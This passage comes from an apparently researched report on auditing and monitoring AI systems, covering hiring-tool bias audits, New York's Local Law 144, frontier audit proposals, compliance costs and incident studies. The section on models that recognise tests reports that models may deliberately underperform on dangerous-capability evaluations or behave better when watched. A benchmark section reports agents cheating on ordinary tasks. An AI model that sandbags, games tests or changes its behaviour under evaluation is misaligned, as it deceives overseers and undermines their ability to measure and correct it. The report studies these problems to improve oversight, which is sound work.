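An evaluator's beliefs can bias its work, as can its financial ties. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for being close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has long worried about catastrophic risks from AI. Those worries might lead an evaluator to exaggerate a danger, just as wanting to please a client might lead it to play one down. Having evaluators with different backgrounds test the same model and publish their methods would let others see where the results depend on judgement. This is better than excluding everyone with strong views on AI risk, which would remove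 many of the people who know most about it.

### What each kind of access can show

Even a competent, independent assessor is of limited use without access to the relevant evidence. In the hiring example, an update to the underlying language model made the CV-screening tool mark people down for gaps in employment. The table shows how much of that fault an assessor could find with each of four kinds of access.

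| Access | What the assessor could establish | What could remain hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | The provider's test CVs contain hardly any employment gaps | Whether the tool penalises gaps |
| Queries to the tool | A CV scores lower when it has a gap | How many real applicants lost their place |
| Logs | Women's shortlisting rate for warehouse jobs fell to 70% of men's | Why it fell |
| Model internals | Which information in a CV changes the score | How much recruiters rely on the score |

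A few hundred queries can provide strong evidence. Suppose an assessor submits 200 pairs of CVs that are identical except that one shows a year's gap in employment. In 20 pairs only the CV without the gap reaches the shortlist, and in two pairs only the one with the gap does. If gaps made no difference, those 22 pairs should split about evenly, and chance would produce a split this uneven only about once in 8,000 tests. But the assessor has to think of testing for employment gaps, whereas logs can reveal a problem that nobody thought of, as long as they record the relevant data.

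Assessors of a general-purpose model often want to know what it is capable of, which is harder to establish. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that tests reveal only a lower bound on capability, so they can prove that a model has a dangerous ability but not that it lacks one. A model that answers 60% of a set of cybersecurity questions correctly will probably do about as well on similar questions, but an attacker isn't limited to those questions and may find a method the evaluators never tried.

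Access to a model's internals narrows this gap but does not close it. An evaluator who can retrain a copy of the model may bring out an ability that ordinary questions miss, and one who can read its internal calculations may find signs that it is withholding something. Apollo Research (2026), an evaluator that argues for such access and has an interest in getting it, points out that AI agents choose their own strategies, which makes their behaviour harder to predict and verify. The point is sound, because nobody can write a test for every strategy an agent might choose.

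Outside evaluators usually get limited access, little technical information and little time. Developers have a legitimate reason for some of these limits, since anyone who copies a model's parameters can run it without safeguards. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the developer's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could also analyse or summarise information that is too sensitive to share directly. Auditors would then also have to check that system, particularly if the developer had built it.

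### Why a verdict goes out of date

An assessment covers one version of a system under one set of conditions. If an auditor approves the CV-screening tool in February and the supplier replaces the language model in March, the February results are not evidence about the new model. If the supplier updates the tool monthly, an annual audit examines one version in twelve. The conditions can also change while the software stays the same, as with the winter light in the railway station.

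Brundage and colleagues estimate that parts of an accurate audit can become misleading "within days or weeks". They propose that each finding state the assumptions it depends on and expire automatically when one of them stops being true. The February approval might have been valid only for a named version of the language model and only while women's shortlisting rate stayed above 80% of men's in every job category. The March update would then have ended the approval before any applicant lost out.

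Repeating a full audit after every update would be far too expensive. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose matching the frequency of each check to how fast its subject changes. Auditors would examine a company's management and safety culture periodically, review major releases and serious incidents as they happen, and monitor the model's behaviour automatically. Automatic monitoring costs little per test but needs a stable connection to the live system. If the company controls that connection, the auditor also needs a way to confirm that it is testing the version customers use.

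### Models that recognise a test

Even a test of the right version can mislead if the model behaves differently when tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that a growing number of advanced models can detect when they are being tested. This matters for policy because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind base decisions about releases and safeguards on risk thresholds, and use test results to judge whether a model has reached them. A model that recognises a test of dangerous abilities could deliberately do badly. In an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends, it could behave better than usual.

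A model that suspects it is being tested may not change its behaviour, but if it does, the results could be heavily distorted. Suppose a model breaks its rules in 5% of real tasks, but in only 1% of tasks when it suspects a test. If it suspects one in 90% of the evaluators' cases, they will measure a rate of 1.4% (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 5%), less than a third of the true rate. More test cases would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error. Monitoring after release might reveal the true rate, but the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports signs, from tests before release, that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

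Ordinary safety tests often use deliberately difficult or extreme prompts, which models can easily recognise as tests. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* partly addresses this by simulating everyday use. It reports that models suspect a test in these simulations about as often as they do in real use, which makes the results a better guide to how often a model will misbehave after release. The method is less useful for extreme situations that rarely come up in everyday use. Outsiders may also struggle to copy it, because the most realistic source material is users' private conversations, which the developer holds.

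### New York's compulsory audits of hiring tools

Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* calls New York City's Local Law 144 one of the first laws in the world to require an independent audit of algorithms for bias. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) sets out the duties. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen applicants or choose people for promotion must hire an independent auditor every year to compare how the tool selects or scores people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. The maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation per day.

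The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human decision. An employer that treats the CV-screening tool's score as one of several equally important factors could conclude that no audit is necessary. The employer makes that assessment itself and doesn't have to publish it.

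In an early study, *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students look for the required documents from 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because some had no such tool and others may have decided that theirs did not meet the law's definition.

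In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The responsible city department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff checked the same audits and found at least 17 potential cases. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of these never reached the department. According to DLA Piper, the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

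The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt add that the department kept incomplete documentation and did little on its own initiative. The department has agreed to most of the recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. Both accounts come from firms that advise employers and may get more work if employers expect stricter enforcement, but the figures are the Comptroller's.

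Better enforcement would help with these failures, but it would not fix the limits of the audit itself. The law sets no minimum ratio between groups, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool. An annual average can also hide a serious fault. In the hiring example, women's shortlisting rate for warehouse jobs fell to 70% of men's in April. If the tool shortlisted women and men at the same rate for all other jobs, the ratio across all jobs that month would still be 0.96, and a yearly figure would be even closer to 1.

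Because the law required employers to publish their audits, the Comptroller, as an outsider, could compare the city's conclusions with those documents and discover that officials had missed most of the potential problems. Under the AI Act, the internal assessment of a hiring tool is not public, so nobody outside the authorities could make the same comparison.

### Proposals for auditing frontier developers

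Brundage and colleagues want to build a profession of private auditors for the companies with the most capable models. Auditors would use non-public information to verify a company's safety and security claims and compare its practices with relevant standards. They would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction. They would also examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, because a model can cause harm before the company sells it.

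The proposal grades audits on four "AI Assurance Levels", according to how much confidence they justify. At the first level, which corresponds to the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they see more non-public information and examine a wider range of the company's risks. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible. Without a public grade, customers might not know whether an audit involved two weeks of interviews or six months inside the company.

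Brundage and colleagues propose a body to oversee AI auditors, like the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of listed companies. The new body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also want legal protection for good-faith safety research, and government purchasing rules that require audits. Several contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that evaluate AI, so their employers could gain from the increased demand for audits. But most of the safeguards they recommend would restrict those organisations, which makes the proposal look less self-serving.

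A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that a proposed US law, the FRONTIER Act, would create a market for independent verification and eventually attract engineers, auditors and insurers. The commentary also notes that most of the expertise is now inside the companies that build the models. A law can create demand for audits within months, but training enough auditors takes years. If demand grows much faster than the supply of experts, companies may get quick audits from people who don't understand the technology. Auditing only the few most advanced developers at first would reduce that risk.

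Auditors will need secure premises and equipment as well as expertise. Even the AI Security Institute, one of the best-equipped evaluators in the world, has had an incident during testing in which an AI system did not behave as intended. According to the Frontier Model Forum, results from different assessors are also hard to compare because there are no technical standards for testing advanced capabilities.

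### Repeating the same tests in public

One way to make results comparable is to run identical tests on every new model. The security company Gray Swan does this with its tracker, which had 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models in early December 2026. Its researchers write the tests, apply them to new releases and publish every result. One benchmark measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, from the same family and dated six days earlier, cheated in 18.6%. A report on one Gemini 4 model would therefore have been a poor guide to how the other behaved.

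Gray Swan also pays members of the public to attack models in competitions. In the November competition, 0.3% of attempts succeeded against the most resistant model and 11.4% against the least resistant. Even at 0.3%, somebody who made 1,000 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts were independent.

Gray Swan keeps its benchmark questions private so that they stay out of models' training data, so outsiders can't judge how good the questions are. Publishing them would soon make the tests useless, but Gray Swan could let an independent laboratory inspect a sample. Gray Swan is also an AI security company, with commercial interests in the field it measures. But the tracker has a published independence policy, a record of changes and a way to report errors, so readers can check some of its work.

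These tests cover models and agents rather than the products that other companies build on them, so an employer cannot learn from the tracker whether its CV-screening tool penalises employment gaps. But an equality body or a regulator could run a similar programme for hiring tools, sending a fresh set of paired CVs to every tool on the market each quarter and publishing the results. It would need the right to test each tool without the maker's permission, and enough new CVs that makers could not prepare for them.

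## Can organisations keep up monitoring across many systems?

An organisation can monitor a few important AI systems well if it pays for the work, but hardly any could afford to check all their systems as thoroughly. Some failures are hard to see from inside one organisation because its suppliers and customers hold part of the evidence. Organisations also have reasons not to look too closely, since they must deal with any fault they find.

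### One failure, three companies

In the hiring example, a March update to a supplier's language model made the CV-screening tool mark people down for gaps in employment. The table shows what each company had available in April.

| | What it could see | What it could not see | What it had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Its own test scores and the traffic from its customers | Who reached a shortlist | Give the tool's maker the information and technical help agreed in their contract |
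| Maker of the tool | Scores and shortlists from employers that share data | How the update had changed the model | Correct the tool and inform employers and the authority |
| Employer | Its own applicants | Results at the other 199 employers | Follow the instructions for use and report a suspected risk |

According to a paper that Rao and colleagues cite, a model developer learns how people use its model only if its customers monitor that use and report back. The developer in this example may even have seen better test scores after the update. Only the tool's maker had enough data to notice the fault, but it knew the least about the cause.

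Suppose the maker now asks the developer for a repair. The most useful evidence is the CVs of the women the tool rejected, but those women sent their CVs to an employer to get a job, and data protection law may not allow anyone to pass them on for debugging. Even if it does, the maker may have promised its customers confidentiality. The developer may also regard the details of the update as a trade secret.

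Missing information can make a fault impossible to find. Rao and colleagues describe an exercise in which teams had to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without that access failed. One exercise is limited evidence, but the maker of the CV-screening tool is in much the same position as the team that lacked the data.

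The maker could avoid the privacy problem by writing 50 pairs of fictional CVs that reproduce the fault. The CVs would contain no personal data, and the developer could test every later version of its model on them. But they would be more useful for fixing a known fault than for finding a new one.

The tool's maker remains responsible for correcting it throughout. The developer probably has no duty under the AI Act to look for this kind of bias, because it is not a systemic risk. According to Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, providers and deployers outside the EU have the same duties if people use the system's output in the EU.

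### AI that is missing from the inventory

An organisation cannot monitor a system it doesn't know about. "Not knowing who's using what systems where" was an obstacle for participants in NIST's workshops, particularly when staff used their own accounts or devices.

Suppose a recruiter pastes 60 CVs into a chatbot on a personal account and asks for the best ten. The employer has no log and cannot tell which version of the model ranked the applicants. The chatbot's developer has a record of the conversation but does not know which company was hiring. If a rejected applicant complains, neither can easily reconstruct what happened. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a company that uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose can become its provider, although it is doubtful that this would apply to an employer that did not know about the use.

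The employer can search its network traffic and expense claims for AI services, but it would miss a chatbot on the recruiter's own phone. A ban may push more use onto personal phones. An approved tool that works equally well seems more promising, because it leaves a log and gives staff less reason to use other tools. Rao and colleagues note, though, that some employees with access to approved tools still use their personal accounts for certain questions. An anonymous staff survey would at least show the employer how large the problem is.

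Workshop participants singled out the later effects of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as hard to track. One pointed out that other people can retrain a model to produce child sexual abuse material, and that many organisations do not monitor for this. A developer can watch public websites for modified versions of its model but cannot see what happens on private computers.

Monitoring is in some ways easier for an organisation that uses an open-weight model. The model stays the same until the organisation replaces it, so an unannounced update like the one in March cannot happen. The organisation can also keep all the logs on its own servers. However, nobody is obliged to warn it when another user discovers a fault. If it builds its own hiring tool on the model, it also takes on all the work of a provider.

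### What does compliance cost?

The press has reported that the European Commission expects compliance to cost between €23,850 and €40,400 per high-risk system. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, explains that this range covers the extra cost for systems already subject to product-safety and quality-management rules, and that compliance would cost more for other systems. But Mills does not name the Commission document that the figures come from.

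The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the Omnibus proposal, gives lower figures, with a theoretical maximum of about €10,000 for a company that follows standard business procedures, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to verify some systems. Both figures come from the Commission's 2021 impact assessment. The document also states that no reliable calculations exist, because most of the Act did not yet apply. The press range is therefore best treated as unconfirmed.

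Other estimates are many times higher.

| Source | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Mueller, in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* | Up to €400,000 | A small or mid-sized company with a high-risk system |
| DIGITALEUROPE (2026) | Up to €319,000, then up to €150,000 a year | A small or mid-sized company that develops a high-risk system |
| German AI Association, cited in The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* | €300,000 a year, plus over €200,000 and €100,000 | Operation, certification and staff |

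Much of the difference between the 2021 figures comes from the cost of a quality management system, which Mueller included at hundreds of thousands of euros and Commission staff left out. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), staff left it out because most companies that make AI already have such a system. That reasoning is fair for a medical device maker but much less so for an eight-person start-up that makes a hiring tool.

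Some of the higher figures also have problems. CEPS (2021), the think tank whose researchers worked on the Commission's cost study, objected that Mueller's total of €31 billion seemed to apply the cost of high-risk systems to all AI investment, when only about 10% of systems would bear it. DIGITALEUROPE mentions studies that put the initial cost at €600,000, but this equals the sum of the German association's three figures, one of which is an annual cost. Both associations represent companies that would have to pay these costs.

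None of these estimates separates monitoring from the other costs, but the CV-screening tool's monitoring plan allows a rough calculation. Staff check 400 CVs by hand every month, which takes 400 hours a year at five minutes each. Recruiters also reread 500 rejected CVs every quarter, which takes about 333 hours a year at ten minutes each. At €40 an hour, the labour cost the Commission assumes for information services, the two checks cost about €29,300 a year. This excludes the plan's six other checks, as well as storing logs and investigating alarms, which the tool's maker must also pay for.

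AI agents take longer to check, so checking them is likely to cost more. Rao and colleagues cite a prediction that developers will have to accept a "monitorability tax", for example by releasing a slightly less capable agent whose behaviour people can still follow.

Even with money, organisations can't fix a shortage of skilled staff quickly. One workshop participant complained that months can pass before a new employee can start. Another warned that an organisation without enough AI experts could end up with "blind spots and overconfidence". Many member states also told the Commission that their regulators were short of money and staff for supervising AI and had to compete with private companies for the same experts.

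### Fifty systems and a small team

Suppose a bank uses 50 AI systems. If it spent 733 hours a year on each, as the two checks above require, it would need 19 full-time employees. Most organisations therefore have to sort their systems by risk and spend most of their monitoring time on the ones that could do the most harm. The hours below are illustrative.

| Tier | Number of systems | Hours per system each year | Total hours |
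|---|---|---|---|
| High, such as credit scoring and hiring | 5 | 733 | 3,665 |
| Medium, such as a customer-service chatbot | 15 | 180 | 2,700 |
| Low, such as a spam filter or meeting summaries | 30 | 10 | 300 |
| **All systems** | **50** | | **6,665** |

This takes about three and a half employees instead of 19, but the bank learns very little about the 30 systems in the lowest tier. Ten hours is enough to check 120 outputs at five minutes each. If a system's error rate starts at 5%, it must rise to about 11% before a sample of that size has an 80% chance of revealing the increase.

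Sorting by risk also fails if a system is in the wrong tier. A tool that summarises meetings belongs in the lowest tier until managers start using its summaries to decide on promotions. The software and the contract stay the same, so nothing prompts anyone to reclassify it. The inventory therefore has to record what people use each system for, and somebody has to check with them from time to time whether that has changed.

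A central monitoring platform can also save work by collecting logs from many systems and applying the same alarms to all of them. A small team can then look after dozens of systems, and the bank needs only one set of rules on who may read the logs. The Commission expects a similar saving among regulators. It estimates that the AI Office would need 55 full-time staff to supervise some AI systems, compared with 117 if the member states supervised them.

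A central platform works best for measurements that every system has in common, such as response times and changes in inputs, but these reveal little about whether a loan decision was right. It also puts a great deal of personal data in one place, and a fault in the platform could hide problems in all 50 systems at once. A sensible division is for the central team to run the logs and alarms while the lending department defines what counts as an error in credit scoring and labels the cases. The lending department will then need to set aside staff time, which is easy to overlook if the organisation expects the platform to handle all the monitoring.

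### How many organisations monitor their AI?

Surveys provide more information about the difficulties organisations expect than about how many of them monitor their systems. In September 2025, the Commission surveyed companies that had volunteered to follow parts of the AI Act early and received 44 responses, nearly half of them from companies with more than 750 employees. Asked about difficulties, 75% mentioned unclear requirements and a lack of guidance, and 52.5% mentioned late standards. At a round table the same month, participants described post-market monitoring as difficult, and businesses said that approaches vary greatly between sectors.

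The Commission ran this survey itself and used the results to support its proposal to delay the high-risk rules. Companies that wanted a delay also had a reason to stress the difficulties. One of the resulting figures is weaker than it looks. The Commission estimated that compliance would cost 34% more on average without harmonised standards:

| Expected increase in costs | Share of respondents |
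|---|---|
| Over 80% | 20% |
| 50–80% | 13.33% |
| 20–50% | 26.67% |
| No figure given | 40% |

Taking the middle of each range, and 80% for the top group, gives an average of 34% (0.20 × 80 + 0.1333 × 65 + 0.2667 × 35 = 34). The Commission therefore seems to have counted everyone who gave no figure as expecting no increase. Without them, the average would be about 57%. The percentages also fit a sample of only 15 or 30 answers, which is very little support for the claim that a delay would save companies €68 million to €204 million a year.

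Even a large survey could mislead if it only asked companies whether they monitor their AI, because a company that tracks only response times could truthfully say yes. A more useful survey would pick one of each company's systems at random and ask when somebody last measured its error rate, and on how many cases.

### A study of 480 public failures

In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) also looked for signs of monitoring in reports of AI failures. They started with 1,365 records from the public AI Incident Database, kept those from 2020 to 2026, and removed scams, misinformation, copyright disputes and other less relevant cases, leaving 480 incidents. They then used automated text analysis to look for evidence that the organisations had done what the AI Act, NIST's framework and the GDPR describe.

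In 77.1% of the 480 incidents, Mumtaz and colleagues found no evidence of the monitoring that Article 72 describes. Organisations had detected only 24 of the incidents through their own monitoring. The researchers classed 87.5% of those 24 as fully or partly compliant with Article 72, compared with 5.3% of the incidents that outsiders detected. They conclude that internal monitoring may be the most effective step an organisation can take.

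These figures cannot support that conclusion. The researchers searched reports for keywords, and a journalist covering a wrongful arrest has little reason to mention the software maker's monitoring plan, even if the plan was excellent. The researchers accept that missing public documents can reflect a gap in reporting, but they still describe the 77.1% as "non-compliance". They have not yet compared their automated classifications with the judgement of legal experts.

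These organisations also could not have broken Article 72, which has no practical effect before December 2027. Even then, it will cover only high-risk systems within the Act's scope. The researchers treated the GDPR as relevant to only 219 of the incidents, but scored all 480 against Article 72.

The contrast between 87.5% and 5.3% is partly a result of the method. The researchers judged compliance with Article 72 by monitoring keywords and how the incident came to light, so incidents that organisations detected themselves scored better partly for that reason. The statistical test shows that the gap is not due to chance, but it can't correct for this effect of the scoring. A company that announces its own fault is also more likely to describe its monitoring than a journalist who exposes one.

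Much the same keywords probably produced both the Article 72 and NIST results in Mumtaz and colleagues' study, since the share of all incidents with signs of monitoring is 9.4% under both Article 72 and the study's equivalent category for NIST. This weakens their claim that NIST's framework provides independent confirmation, which they base on internally detected incidents also scoring better there, by 95.8% to 58.1%. The study's labels for NIST's categories are also wrong.

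| Category | Label in the study | Subject in NIST's framework |
|---|---|---|
| MANAGE 1 | Ongoing monitoring | Deciding which risks matter most and responding to them |
| MANAGE 2 | Risk response | Increasing benefits and reducing harm, including by switching a system off |
| MANAGE 3 | Communication and transparency | Risks from third parties, including pre-trained models |
| MANAGE 4 | Decommissioning | Plans for response, recovery and communication, including monitoring after release |

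The study's best result for NIST is that organisations recalled, suspended or removed the system in 57.5% of incidents. The study counts these actions under MANAGE 4, but they belong under MANAGE 2.

The finding that outsiders detected 95% of the incidents is more solid, though it applies only to failures that became public. A fault that a company repairs before outsiders notice will probably never enter the database. The earlier study of cloud services, in which people reported only a minority of incidents, suggests that a company's own records can look very different. Journalists, users and researchers are important for exposing failures that organisations miss or keep quiet about. Researchers would need access to internal records to find out how many faults organisations catch themselves.

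### Why an organisation might prefer not to look

A company that monitors its AI creates evidence of its own failures. Once the maker of the CV-screening tool knows that women are losing places on shortlists, it must correct the tool and inform the authority. A rejected applicant's lawyer may later ask for the figures and when the company first saw them. If the company never compares men with women, it has no figures to hand over. Rao and colleagues report a similar concern from a workshop participant, who said some organisations have incentives to withhold information that is useful to society but unfavourable to themselves.

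Skipping checks can also be cheaper for a company. The two manual checks on the CV-screening tool cost about €29,300 a year. If a public scandal would cost the company €1 million, the checks pay for themselves only if they prevent a scandal that would otherwise have at least a 2.9% chance of happening each year. A company that expects nobody to notice the bias could decide to skip them, especially since rejected applicants bear most of the harm.

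Fines are meant to give companies a reason to look for faults, since a company that never looks would be in breach of Article 72 once the duty takes effect. But a fine deters only if regulators are likely to impose it, and New York City's weak enforcement of its law on hiring tools shows that this can't be assumed.

In cybersecurity, the European Commission accepts that under-reporting is a long-standing problem, although it estimates that a report takes only about 12 hours of staff time. Using a survey by the security company Cloudflare, it also estimates that organisations covered by EU cybersecurity rules have about 188,800 incidents a year. A database run by the EU's cybersecurity agency received 1,340 reports in 2024, or 0.7% of that number. These figures overstate under-reporting, because many incidents are too minor to report and some countries had not yet put the newest rules into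 national law.

Mumtaz and colleagues argue that binding duties with penalties seem to work better than voluntary ones. This is plausible, but their data do not support it, because the voluntary NIST framework scored best of the three and the AI Act's duties did not yet apply.

Customers may put pressure on suppliers sooner than regulators do. Mills reports that contracts increasingly include guarantees of compliance with AI rules, and that buyers want evidence of how a supplier governs its AI. Mills gives no figures, so it is hard to say how common such contracts are. A guarantee leads to monitoring only if the customer checks whether the supplier keeps it.

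Insurers could reward monitoring with lower premiums, but they first need to know how much it reduces losses. That requires records from many companies, including those with the strongest reasons to keep their failures private.

Lawmakers can make it less risky for a company to look for its own faults. Texas, for example, protects some companies that discover their own violations. The AI Act offers less protection, but Article 99 requires authorities setting a fine to consider whether the company reported its own infringement. A provider that finds and reports a bias can therefore expect a lower fine than one whose bias a journalist exposes. However, the reduction is uncertain, and a provider that keeps quiet may never be fined.
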